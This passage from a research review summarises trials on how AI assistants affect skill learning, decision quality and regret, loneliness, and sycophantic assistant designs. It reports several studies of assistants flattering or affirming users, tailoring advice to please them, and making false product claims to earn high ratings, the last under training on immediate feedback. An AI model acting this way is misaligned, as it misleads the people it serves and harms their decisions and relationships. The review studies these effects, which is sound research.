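| Oreopoulos and Low | Students not assigned to the tutor | One school year | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher |

The longer trials all found gains and most of the short ones found losses, but length probably doesn't explain the difference. In the longer trials, students used assistants set up for teaching, either under a teacher's supervision or as part of a course. None gave students an ordinary chatbot to use as they liked for a term.

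### Does unaided skill matter?

Someone could object that all these exams test an artificial situation. Adults with calculators rarely need to multiply fractions by hand. If a programmer will always have an assistant, it would make more sense to judge the code the two produce together.

This objection is weak for schoolwork. Nobody needs the answer to a practice problem, so a higher practice score matters little if the student has learned less. The objection is much stronger for adults at work, because what they produce is useful in itself. The usual reply in their case is that people need skill to check what the assistant gives them.

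The Turkish trial provides some direct evidence on whether students check a chatbot's answers. The researchers' estimates imply that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 36 points out of 100 on problems it always got right. On problems where its reasoning always failed, students using it were estimated to score slightly lower than classmates who had only a textbook. Students who could spot a bad answer should at least have kept up with those classmates. But GPT-4 made far more errors than current models, which rarely fail at school maths. Checking is now needed more in long or unusual tasks, where errors are harder to see.

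The programmers' results are more worrying here because their largest loss was in debugging, the skill people need to find mistakes in AI-written code. But people with the necessary skills can still check AI output poorly. In the Penda trial, trained clinical officers often rejected advice that experts considered sound.

A second reply is that assistants sometimes fail or are unavailable. Bastani and colleagues compare them to autopilot, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has advised pilots to use less so that they can still fly manually. This argument is convincing when a failure is sudden and dangerous, but much less so when someone can wait an hour for a spreadsheet assistant to work again.

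Liu and colleagues argue that children need fractions and reading to learn algebra or to reason critically, even though these may look like jobs for a tool. Their participants were adults, for whom a worse fraction score matters little. The drop in persistence could matter more if it carried over to other work, but the researchers tested participants only on the kind of problem they had just been doing.

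The objection is strongest for skills that software performs reliably and that other skills don't build on. One example is remembering a programming language's exact syntax, which Shen and Tamkin left out of their quiz because a quick query can fix syntax mistakes. The case for unaided skill is strongest for debugging, medical diagnosis and flying, and for the basic skills that children build on. Essay writing falls in between, because people write a routine report mainly for the finished text, but students also learn about a subject by writing about it.

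A fairer trial would test people both alone and with an assistant, and would plant some errors in the assistant's answers. Researchers could then measure people's ability to check answers by counting the errors they caught, instead of inferring it from an exam. None of the trials above used this design.

### Short sessions and years of use

The short experiments mostly measure whether people learn less from one practice session, rather than whether they lose a skill. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. It might build up with daily use, as each missed lesson makes the next one harder, or shrink as people learn when to work alone. Long studies are still uncommon. Chung and colleagues looked at 44 studies from an earlier review of ChatGPT and learning, and found that only 13 had lasted more than eight weeks.

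A study without random assignment found some signs that losses build up over time. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used school records of 26,811 Chinese students over 30 months to compare those who started using AI with those who never did. Within six months of starting, students' homework scores had risen by 18% and their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. The loss on the entrance exams for high school and college took about two years to reach its full size of 18% to 24%, so a short trial would have missed most of it.

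Students chose when to start using AI, and someone who is losing interest in school might begin copying homework and stop studying at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that drops this large were extremely rare among students who didn't use AI, even in the first two years, when hardly anyone used it. That makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't replace random assignment. The evidence on entrance exams is weaker because each student took them only once or twice.

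Keeping the comparison group from using AI would be hard in a randomized trial lasting years. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. People may agree to give up AI for two weeks, but few students would give it up for their whole time at school. It would be more realistic to let everyone use AI, randomly assign some students to a version that withholds answers, and test all the students without AI at the end of every term.

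## Follow-up of people who took an assistant's advice: decision quality and regret

Many people ask an assistant about decisions with lasting effects, such as whether to change jobs or how to repair a friendship. To learn whether the advice was good, researchers have to contact people again later and ask what they did and how it turned out, because exams and profit figures can't show this. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did this in 2025, most people said they had acted on the assistant's advice, but they felt no better than people who had chatted to it about a hobby.

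### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. People in eight of the groups discussed a problem of their own, while those in the ninth, the comparison group, discussed a hobby or interest.

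Two to three weeks later, 2,190 people (95%) completed a second survey. The researchers had offered a higher hourly rate for it and found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the comparison group, who had talked about hobbies but still got advice from GPT-4o.

To measure well-being, the researchers combined 90 questionnaire items on mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into a single score, on which one point is roughly one SD. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the comparison group, probably because talking about a hobby had briefly cheered that group up. By the second survey, the gap had shrunk to 0.02 points, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. This null result rules out all but a tiny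 average benefit over the hobby conversation. There was also no sign that a few people were seriously harmed, since about 6% to 8% of every group had moved above the usual screening threshold for depression or anxiety.

Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Each person also had only one conversation, so the trial provides little evidence about how regular use affects outcomes such as loneliness.

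The eight advice groups used GPT-4o with different instructions. Some versions had extra safety guidance, some had to give concrete steps, and some had the person's demographic details and survey answers. Only this personalisation clearly affected what people did. With it, 77.7% followed the advice, compared with 73.6% without it. People who got personalised advice also had well-being 0.05 points higher at the second survey (range 0.01 to 0.08). But they still did no better than people who had talked about hobbies, so personalisation may only have offset the small harm from dwelling on a problem. The effect is also small enough that it could be due to chance, given the several comparisons made.

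People did not become more careful when more was at stake. A language model rated the main advice in each conversation by how consequential and hard to reverse it was, and more than 60% of people followed even the advice rated high-stakes, though very few conversations reached the top of that scale. The researchers also used a filter that blocked harmful replies and made GPT-4o try again. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message, so a product without such a filter might do more harm.

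### Why people can follow advice without benefiting

Part of the explanation is that the share of people who followed the advice was only 16 percentage points higher in the advice groups than in the comparison group. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice gained 0.11 points more well-being by the second survey than those who didn't. Even if following the advice caused all of this difference, it would raise the advice groups' average well-being by only about 0.02 points (0.16 × 0.11). The trial was too small to detect that, so it doesn't show that following the advice was useless.

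However, people who followed advice about a hobby gained at least as much, which suggests that the content of the advice mattered little. People with the energy to join a choir or phone an old friend may have been about to feel better anyway.

People who say they followed advice may also have changed little. The researchers relied on people's own accounts, and someone whom GPT-4o had told to exercise more could truthfully say they had followed the advice after one walk, which they may have already planned. An assistant that recommends what people already intend to do will have a high rate of uptake but change very little.

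Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. People rated the AI's advice about 0.9 SD higher than the human advice for both quality and trustworthiness. But they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with the AI having lowered donations by as much as £10.

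When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues conclude that it had adapted to the user's point of view. It also affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People may like such advice because it requires little of them. Users made their decision straight after the chat, so the experiment had no follow-up.

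Finally, two or three weeks is a short time for advice to improve someone's life. A person who starts looking for a new job may spend that time writing applications and feeling anxious about them. Luettgau and colleagues also recruited from the general population, and most participants asked about fairly minor problems. Like most of the mothers in the Rosie trial, they may have had little room to improve. The well-being score was so broad that solving one minor problem would hardly have changed it.

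### Good decisions and good results

Evaluators can avoid waiting for long-term results by judging the decision itself. A decision is good if the person used the relevant information they could get, weighed the realistic options, and chose the one that best fitted their aims. The result also depends on luck. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when nobody could have known the result at the time.

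Suppose an assistant advises people who are buying a house to pay £500 for a survey. One house in 50 has a hidden fault that costs £50,000 to repair, and a survey always finds it in time for the buyer to pull out. Without a survey, buyers lose an average of £1,000 to such faults, so the advice is good. But 49 out of 50 houses have no such fault. Buyers who paid to learn this may feel they wasted £500, while those who skipped the survey may feel clever for saving the money.

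A small randomized trial can mislead in the same way. With 50 buyers in each group, there is a 36% chance that nobody in the group without surveys buys a faulty house. The advice would then appear to have left people £500 worse off. With 2,000 in each group, the averages would almost certainly favour the survey. Large trials therefore deal with luck reasonably well, but reviews of individual cases do not, so an expert reviewer should see what the buyer knew at the time and not what happened next.

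Researchers can sometimes remove luck entirely from a measure of decision quality. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds. One fund was strictly better, so choosing the other was a mistake whatever the market did. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, the share fell by almost 30 points. An assistant can therefore change decisions a great deal by pushing people in one direction, which ChatGPT did not do in the donation experiment. Few personal decisions have an option that is better for everyone, so this method has limited use.

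When the best option depends on the person, researchers can test whether people understood their options and got what they wanted. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 201 patients who were considering a knee replacement. Half received educational material. The other half also got an AI tool, not a chatbot, that collected their preferences and predicted each patient's risks and benefits from surgery. The main outcome was a questionnaire score for decision quality, which averaged 84 points with the tool and 71 without it. Treatment matched preference for 91% of patients with the tool and 76% of the others. The two groups were about equally likely to have surgery, so the tool seems to have mainly affected which patients had it.

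Decision quality is a surrogate endpoint in most cases. People value being well informed partly for its own sake, but mainly because informed choices tend to turn out better. A trial that measures only the decision would miss the errors of an assistant that explains the options clearly but gets the risks wrong, unless the questionnaire tests those risks.

### How researchers measure regret

Regret seems to be a more personal measure, because people can weigh the result against everything they care about. It is usually measured with the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut developed in 2003 for healthcare decisions. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues tested the scale on everyday decisions with 2,534 Italian students and found that it worked well there too (*The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, 2022). It could therefore suit many of the decisions people discuss with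 an assistant.

People rate how strongly they agree or disagree with five statements. Each answer earns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, with more points for more regret, and the final score is the average of the five (*More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*). The table shows shortened versions of the statements and the answers of an imaginary person who changed jobs.

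| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree | 25 |
| I regret the choice | Disagree | 25 |
| I would choose the same again | Neither agree nor disagree | 50 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly disagree | 0 |
| The decision was wise | Agree | 25 |

Researchers often count any score above 25 out of 100 as high regret, according to *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*. That threshold is low, since someone who gives the second most favourable answer to every statement already scores 25.

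The share of people with regret depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction*, 41% of patients had no regret on the five-item Decision Regret Scale, but 63% had none on a single question. Much of this gap probably arises because patients had to give the most favourable answer five times to count as free of regret on the scale, but only once on the single question. Scores also vary when the same people answer again. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found a test–retest reliability of 0.71, where 1 would mean perfectly stable scores. This is acceptable for comparing groups, but it makes a single person's score unreliable.

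Outcome bias affects regret as well. The statement about harm is directly about the result, and people's view of whether a choice was wise is likely to depend on how it went. In the knee trial, neither regret nor knee health differed at three months between patients with and without the AI tool. After six to nine months, regret averaged 18 points with the tool and 27 without it, a difference of about 0.4 SD, but patients with the tool also reported much healthier knees. They may have felt less regret because they had decided well or because their knees hurt less.

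People also tend to justify choices they can't undo. Someone who has sold their house and moved abroad has a strong motive to believe it was a good idea, so low regret may partly show that they have come to accept the decision. Nobody sees how the other option would have turned out, either. A person who stayed in a dull job on an assistant's advice may feel no regret because they never met the colleagues they would have liked better elsewhere.

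Random assignment helps with the missing alternative, because the comparison group shows how similar people felt without the advice. It would not correct for self-justification that the assistant itself encouraged. Someone who has doubts about a decision may well take them back to the assistant that recommended it. An assistant that affirms most of what users do, as ChatGPT did in the donation experiment, could easily talk them out of their regret. Its users would then score lower on the scale without having made better decisions. No study described here has tested this, but researchers could do so by preventing a random subset of people from discussing the decision with the assistant again until after the survey.

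Regret may also depend on who made the decision. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports a Canadian survey in which people who felt they had played a passive part in a treatment decision scored about 5 points higher on regret than those who felt they had played an active part. The survey can't show that passivity caused the regret, but it is a reason to check whether people who let an assistant choose for them regret the choice more.

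### Feedback after the consequences

If people judge advice differently once they know the result, developers could train on that later judgement. Waiting months for every piece of feedback would be impractical, so *RLHS*, by Liang and colleagues at Princeton University, proposes simulating the consequences of the advice.

A user who rates a conversation as soon as it ends relies on expectations that the assistant has just influenced. If the assistant falsely told them that a television has the 8K screen they need, they will expect to be happy with it and give a high rating. In hindsight simulation, a language model instead predicts what would happen after the purchase, without relying on what the assistant told the user, and the rating comes after that prediction. Because the assistant's claims don't affect the simulated result, it gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation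 is imperfect.

Liang and colleagues used a language model to play the users as well, and collected 10,000 training examples for each type of advice. They then tested the trained assistants on 200 real people in the shopping experiment described earlier. Each person got a requirement the product had to meet, and buyers could return the product once they knew whether it met the requirement. The researchers counted a return as regret.

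| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (from -1 to 1) | -0.16 | 0.43 |

On the last measure, buying an unsuitable product counts as -1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1. People advised by the first assistant would therefore have done better, on average, if they had bought nothing.

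These results are strong evidence that people can rate bad advice highly right after receiving it, but the setting made the advice unusually easy to judge in hindsight. Whether a television has an 8K screen is a simple fact, so luck played almost no part. Participants were also assigned a requirement instead of having a need of their own, and they gave their later ratings in the same session. Simulating the consequences of leaving a partner would require a model to predict years of someone's life. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with long and complicated effects.

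### Regret in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for regret among real users of Claude. They searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that a user had acted on the assistant's words in a way that did not fit the user's values. They found such signs in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270. They also found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, in 0.048% of conversations.

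Regret typically followed a message that Claude had written or helped to write and that the user had sent to a partner, ex-partner or relative. Some of these users ended up in a worse argument, and some were rejected or blocked. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries written by a language model, which included phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users often complained that the message did not sound like them, a problem that a well-being score or an expert's rating of the message would probably miss.

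Both percentages probably far underestimate how often people come to regret Claude's advice. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would miss someone who lost a friend over a message and never told Claude, or told it in a new chat. The percentages also cover all conversations, including the roughly 40% about software, where users rarely ask for this kind of help. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

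This way of finding regret also makes it harder to interpret the low approval, described earlier, among users who had sent a message that Claude drafted. The classifier often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, so it partly selected for low approval. Users who regretted a message but never said so are missing from that group, and their ratings may have been good. Researchers would learn more by asking a random sample of users a month later whether they had acted on the advice and would do so again.

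### Has any trial used regret as its main outcome?

No randomized trial seems to have used regret about real decisions made with an AI assistant's advice as its main outcome. Regret is a practical main outcome, since *Decision regret after prostate biopsy for prostate cancer diagnosis*, a Korean study that did not involve AI, used it.

Several studies come close to this kind of follow-up. The knee trial measured regret as a secondary outcome, and its tool was not a chatbot. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a small randomized pilot of a chatbot for people considering a genetic test for cancer risk. Regret averaged 17.5 points with the chatbot and 37.1 with usual care, a large difference, but the pilot was too small to show whether the chatbot reduces regret. Stachowicz and Idzikowska made regret a central outcome in *AI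 Advisor or Human Expert?*, but their 212 participants only imagined following or rejecting advice on matters such as a winter jacket or an investment.

Trials of general chatbots in medicine have more often measured decisional conflict, or how unsure people feel about a choice. Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, randomly assigned 125 patients to use ChatGPT before a specialist appointment, after it, or not at all. Decisional conflict did not differ between the groups immediately or three months later. It was low in all of them, so there was little for the chatbot to reduce. UC Davis has registered a chatbot trial that uses the same measure in people with hip or knee arthritis. Patients who feel conflicted tend to have more regret later, but a chatbot could also make people feel sure of a bad choice.

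A trial of regret would not have to be especially large. If scores vary as much as they did in the knee trial, about 300 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. It would be harder to recruit people who are facing a similar decision, such as whether to accept a job offer, and to follow them until they learn how it turned out, which took longer than three months in the knee trial.

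## Trials that add or remove AI conversation in daily life

Talking to an AI assistant every day could change people in ways that no single decision would show, such as seeing friends less often. To test this, some researchers randomly assigned people to start regular conversations with an AI, and others paid regular users to stop. In the largest of these trials, in France, people seem to have enjoyed a month of daily conversations but were lonelier at the end than people who had carried on as usual.

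### Relief after each conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reported encouraging early results for chatbots designed to act as a caring friend. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with such a bot, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after talking to either the bot or the person, did not clearly change after YouTube, and rose by 5 points after doing nothing. The groups were small, with 58 people or fewer in each.

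In a second, week-long experiment, 314 people chatted with a bot built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after chatting. Another 362 people only rated their loneliness once a day. The chat group's average score fell from 37 points before chatting to 31 after, and its scores after chatting were also lower than the other group's.

Loneliness also fell over the week, by about a point a day, but it fell at least as fast among people who never used the bot. If each chat lowered the score by 6 points and the score fell by only about one point from day to day, most of the relief must have worn off before the next session. The experiment therefore shows that the chats helped for a while, but not that a week of them left anyone less lonely. A loneliness score taken right after a chat, like in-session satisfaction, is taken too early to show a lasting effect.

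### A month of personal conversations in France

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, waited longer before measuring. Their experiment covered 12,365 adults, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The researchers asked a randomly chosen half to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. People could use any tool and talk about their experiences, feelings, goals or worries. The other half carried on as usual, including any existing AI use. According to the trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the conversations were scheduled for late January and February 2026.

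Both groups answered the same survey at the start and about four weeks later. They reported their life satisfaction, their loneliness, and how happy and how depressed they had felt the day before. They also reported how many lunches and dinners they had eaten alone in the past week and how often they had met friends or relatives from outside their household. These counts are closer to hard endpoints than a loneliness score is, because someone else could have observed the meals and meetings.

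The analysis plan *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* sets out opposite predictions. Daily conversations with AI might help people understand their feelings and give them more energy for friends and family, or they might keep people brooding on their problems and replace human company. The researchers committed to neither prediction, so they are less likely to have gone looking for harm.

The results matched the pessimistic prediction. People who were asked to talk to an AI did this much more than before, and they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the comparison group. They also ate dinner alone more often and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time with friends and family.

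Yet Osmonbekov also reports that the same group rated their AI conversations as enjoyable. If so, this is the clearest case so far of people liking conversations that didn't leave them better off. Both results are averages, so the people who enjoyed the conversations most were not necessarily the ones who became lonelier. Osmonbekov adds that these ratings were higher than the comparison group's, but only people who had talked to an AI about personal matters could give a rating, so that comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

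The paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and a trial this large can detect very small effects. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to complete both surveys, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 SD. If life satisfaction has an SD of 2 points on its 0 to 10 scale, that difference is about a tenth of a point. The rise in loneliness could be real but too small for most people to notice.

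The effect of the conversations themselves is probably larger than the measured difference. The planned analysis compared everyone asked to have daily conversations with everyone not asked, whether or not they complied. This keeps the two groups comparable, but it makes the measured difference smaller if some people skipped days or some in the comparison group already confided in ChatGPT. The researchers can't say exactly how much smaller, because they never saw the conversations and relied on participants to report how many days they had them.

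It is less clear why the conversations did harm. Fréget suggested to Fortune that an AI may sometimes reinforce people's grievances or prolong their rumination, which leaves them less inclined to go out or call someone. Discussing worries may also have contributed to the harm, whoever or whatever people talked to. In Luettgau and colleagues' British trial, people who had just discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, though both groups talked to GPT-4o. Asking a third group in France to write about their worries in a diary every day would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from that of dwelling on problems.

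### Chatbots against a journal, a stranger and word games

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial that Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, some students chatted with "Sam", a bot the team designed as an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a randomly chosen first-year student they did not know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

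Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% both among those who texted a chatbot and among those who wrote in a journal. Students reported less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, so a study that only measured mood right after each chat would have found a benefit. As in the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, feeling better after a chat did not lead to less loneliness overall.

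Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can give support as well as receive it. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student is also someone to sit with at lunch. The students who texted each other were the most likely to keep texting after the study. The researchers caution that their results do not show that chatbots make people lonelier, and that a bot might help isolated older people more than students surrounded by possible friends.

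Osmonbekov mentions a New York programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This is weak evidence on its own, because loneliness also fell in the week-long experiment among people who only answered questions about their loneliness.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games, a non-social activity. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in a broader measure of social health. People who thought of Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, but these were their own impressions.

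These null results don't contradict the French one. With about 90 to 100 people in each group, a trial that compares final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 SD, nearly seven times the smallest difference the French researchers planned to detect. Either small trial could easily have missed a modest rise or fall in loneliness.

### Two weeks without AI

All of these trials asked people to use a chatbot in a way they had not chosen, mostly for company. People mainly use general assistants for practical tasks, though, and many have done so for years. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that instead took AI away from people who already used it. Zhao explains in Dolan's *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (2026) that most earlier experiments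 had studied people starting to use AI, and the team wanted to learn about sustained use.

The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Most (84%) used it mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days for an $80 bonus, and the other 319 to give them up for one day for $5.71. Because both groups took a break, participants were less likely to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

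A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from a phone or another computer, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports. Among those who finished the two weeks, 81% of the long-break group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the long-break group than in the one-day group, with a plausible range from about 0.01 to 0.19. This small effect would leave the average person on the long break less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group. The long-break group also reported seeing people in person more often and having more social support. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not clearly change. The researchers did not measure how much work people got done in that time, so they can't say whether the break reduced it.

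Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD (range about 0.03 to 0.30). The benefit had not obviously faded, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that it grew.

The true effect may be even smaller than the estimate. The researchers had planned the study to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, three times what they found, and a study that is too small to detect an effect reliably is likely to reach statistical significance only if it overestimates that effect. Their main analysis also differed from the one they had registered, though the registered analysis gave similar estimates.

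Attrition was also uneven. Unusually, the study lost more of the one-day group (26%) than the long-break group (14%) by the end of the two weeks, probably because the long-break group had much more money at stake. The researchers gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts and got similar results. But this corrects only for differences they had measured, and if less lonely people were more likely to leave the one-day group, the break would look better than it was.

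### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues propose that giving up a work tool would make people less lonely because many practical questions used to start a conversation. Someone who wants a recipe can ask their mother, and someone stuck on a slide can ask a colleague. ChatGPT may well give a better answer, and it is always available, but asking it replaces a small exchange that would have kept the relationship going. Giving up ChatGPT could also have made people lonelier, since an assistant that saves an hour of work leaves an hour for seeing friends.

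Participants' accounts offer some support for this explanation. At the end of the break, the researchers asked participants how their social lives had changed. Only 7.7% of responses described things like asking family for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. Slightly more (9.2%) mentioned extra free time or fewer distractions from using their devices less, and 42% reported little or no change. The question was general, so people may have asked others for help without thinking to mention it.

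The effect of stopping on loneliness was unrelated to how much time people normally spent with AI each day. If assistants replace requests for help, the heaviest users should have gained most. The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts. The researchers suggest that long use builds an assistant into people's routines, which is plausible, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result.

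People who were socialising more after the first week also tended to be less lonely at the end. Random assignment doesn't show whether socialising reduced their loneliness, because people who start to feel less lonely may go out more. Part of the benefit could also come from giving up any absorbing screen habit. Zhao and colleagues note that people who left social media in experiments also became more active offline. Researchers could test this by blocking another site that people use daily, such as YouTube, for a second group.

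### Starting and stopping as tests

| Trial | What people did | Comparator | Follow-up | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatted with a companion bot daily | Daily questions only | 7 days | Lower just after each chat |
| Canadian student trial | Chatted with a supportive bot daily | One-sentence journal | 2 weeks | No clear difference (null result) |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatted with Replika daily | Word games | 3 weeks | No clear difference (null result) |
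| Fréget and colleagues | Had a personal AI conversation daily | Life as usual | 4 weeks | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI for 14 days | Gave up AI for one day | 4 weeks | 0.10 SD lower during the break, 0.16 SD lower two weeks after it |

More AI use went with more loneliness in the French trial, and less AI use went with less loneliness in the American one. Neither result can directly confirm the other, because the French researchers added conversations about feelings, while the American researchers removed mostly questions about work and errands.

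The French trial estimates what happens to people who talk to an AI about their lives because a researcher asked them to, and people who choose to do so are different. In a survey by CRÉDOC, a French research centre, 40% of people who used AI for emotional or social purposes said they were often or always lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year without random assignment. They found signs that loneliness may lead people to turn to AI for companionship, and that doing so may make them lonelier. Someone with nobody to call late at night might benefit more from a chatbot than the average French adult does, or might come to depend on it more.

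A trial could more closely reflect how people use AI companions by choice if it recruited people who were about to install a companion app and asked a random half to wait three months. Like other waiting-list trials, it would show only the early effects.

Trials that remove AI study people whose habits have already formed, and they will become more useful as people who have never used an assistant become harder to find. But the effects of stopping are not simply the reverse of the effects of starting. Someone who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks may ask colleagues for help because the arrangement is temporary and the experiment gives them something to talk about. Nobody knows whether they would still be asking after a year. The design also leaves out the people who depend on AI most, because only those willing to give it up for $40 a week could join.

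Participants in both trials knew what they had been asked to do, so their expectations could have affected their answers. Many people believe that AI isolates its users, and that belief would push people who started using it in France towards reporting harm and people who stopped using it in the United States towards reporting benefit. Both biases would make AI look worse, so they would not cancel out. The American results give some reassurance, because participants did not also report a better mood, as they probably would have if they had only been giving the expected answers.

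Two weeks after the break in the American trial, people who had given up AI for 14 days reported spending less time on it than the comparison group did (0.43 SD less). But ChatGPT usage data from the 326 participants who shared it showed no clear difference between the groups in messages or time. The data were noisy and did not cover other assistants, so the self-reports may have been accurate. Participants may also have overestimated how much the break had changed their AI use, and the same could be true of how many people they said they saw.

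Other people could help record social contact, though not loneliness. Researchers could ask a participant's partner or flatmate to note which dinners the two shared, without revealing whether the participant had been asked to use AI. In a small flat, the partner or flatmate might still find out.

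## Trials that compare one assistant design with another

A company that makes an assistant usually has to decide which version to release, such as a warm one or a businesslike one, rather than whether people should have AI at all. A trial against no AI doesn't settle that choice, because two versions could both help, or both do harm, by different amounts. Comparing versions also reduces the effect of participants' expectations, which was a problem in the French and American trials, because everyone has an assistant and nobody needs to know which version they got.

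Users' preferences are a poor guide to choosing between assistant designs. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant left people more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to take responsibility for it and repair it. They still trusted and preferred the sycophantic version. A newer trial followed people for three weeks.

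### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) describe five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. For the fourth, the longest, they recruited 1,400 US adults who matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none.

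All three assistants ran on the same dated version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone and format. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to agree with the user and support their views. Language models tend to flatter even without such instructions, so the researchers used a second model call to remove any affirming language from each of the neutral version's replies. The challenging version started from a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws in their reasoning.

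People with an assistant had 12 conversations, four a week, on topics they picked from a list of 16. About 84% finished all 12, with no clear difference between the three versions of the assistant. The researchers wrote the topics around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that an assistant's agreement could do harm. The effects may be smaller when people ask about more ordinary matters.

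The analysis covers 1,364 people. This table compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one.

| Measure | When people answered | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the assistant, finding it helpful, feeling better afterwards | After each conversation | Higher on all three |
| Certainty about one's own view | After each conversation | No clear difference (null result) |
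| How much people preferred close friends and family to the assistant for advice | Weekly | 0.37 points less on a 7-point scale (0.19 SD) |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | During the three weeks | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 SD lower) |
| Time spent with others | During the three weeks | 0.03 SD lower (null result) |
| Feeling understood by other people | Start and end | 0.08 SD lower (null result) |
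| Intellectual humility | Start and end | 0.01 SD higher (null result) |
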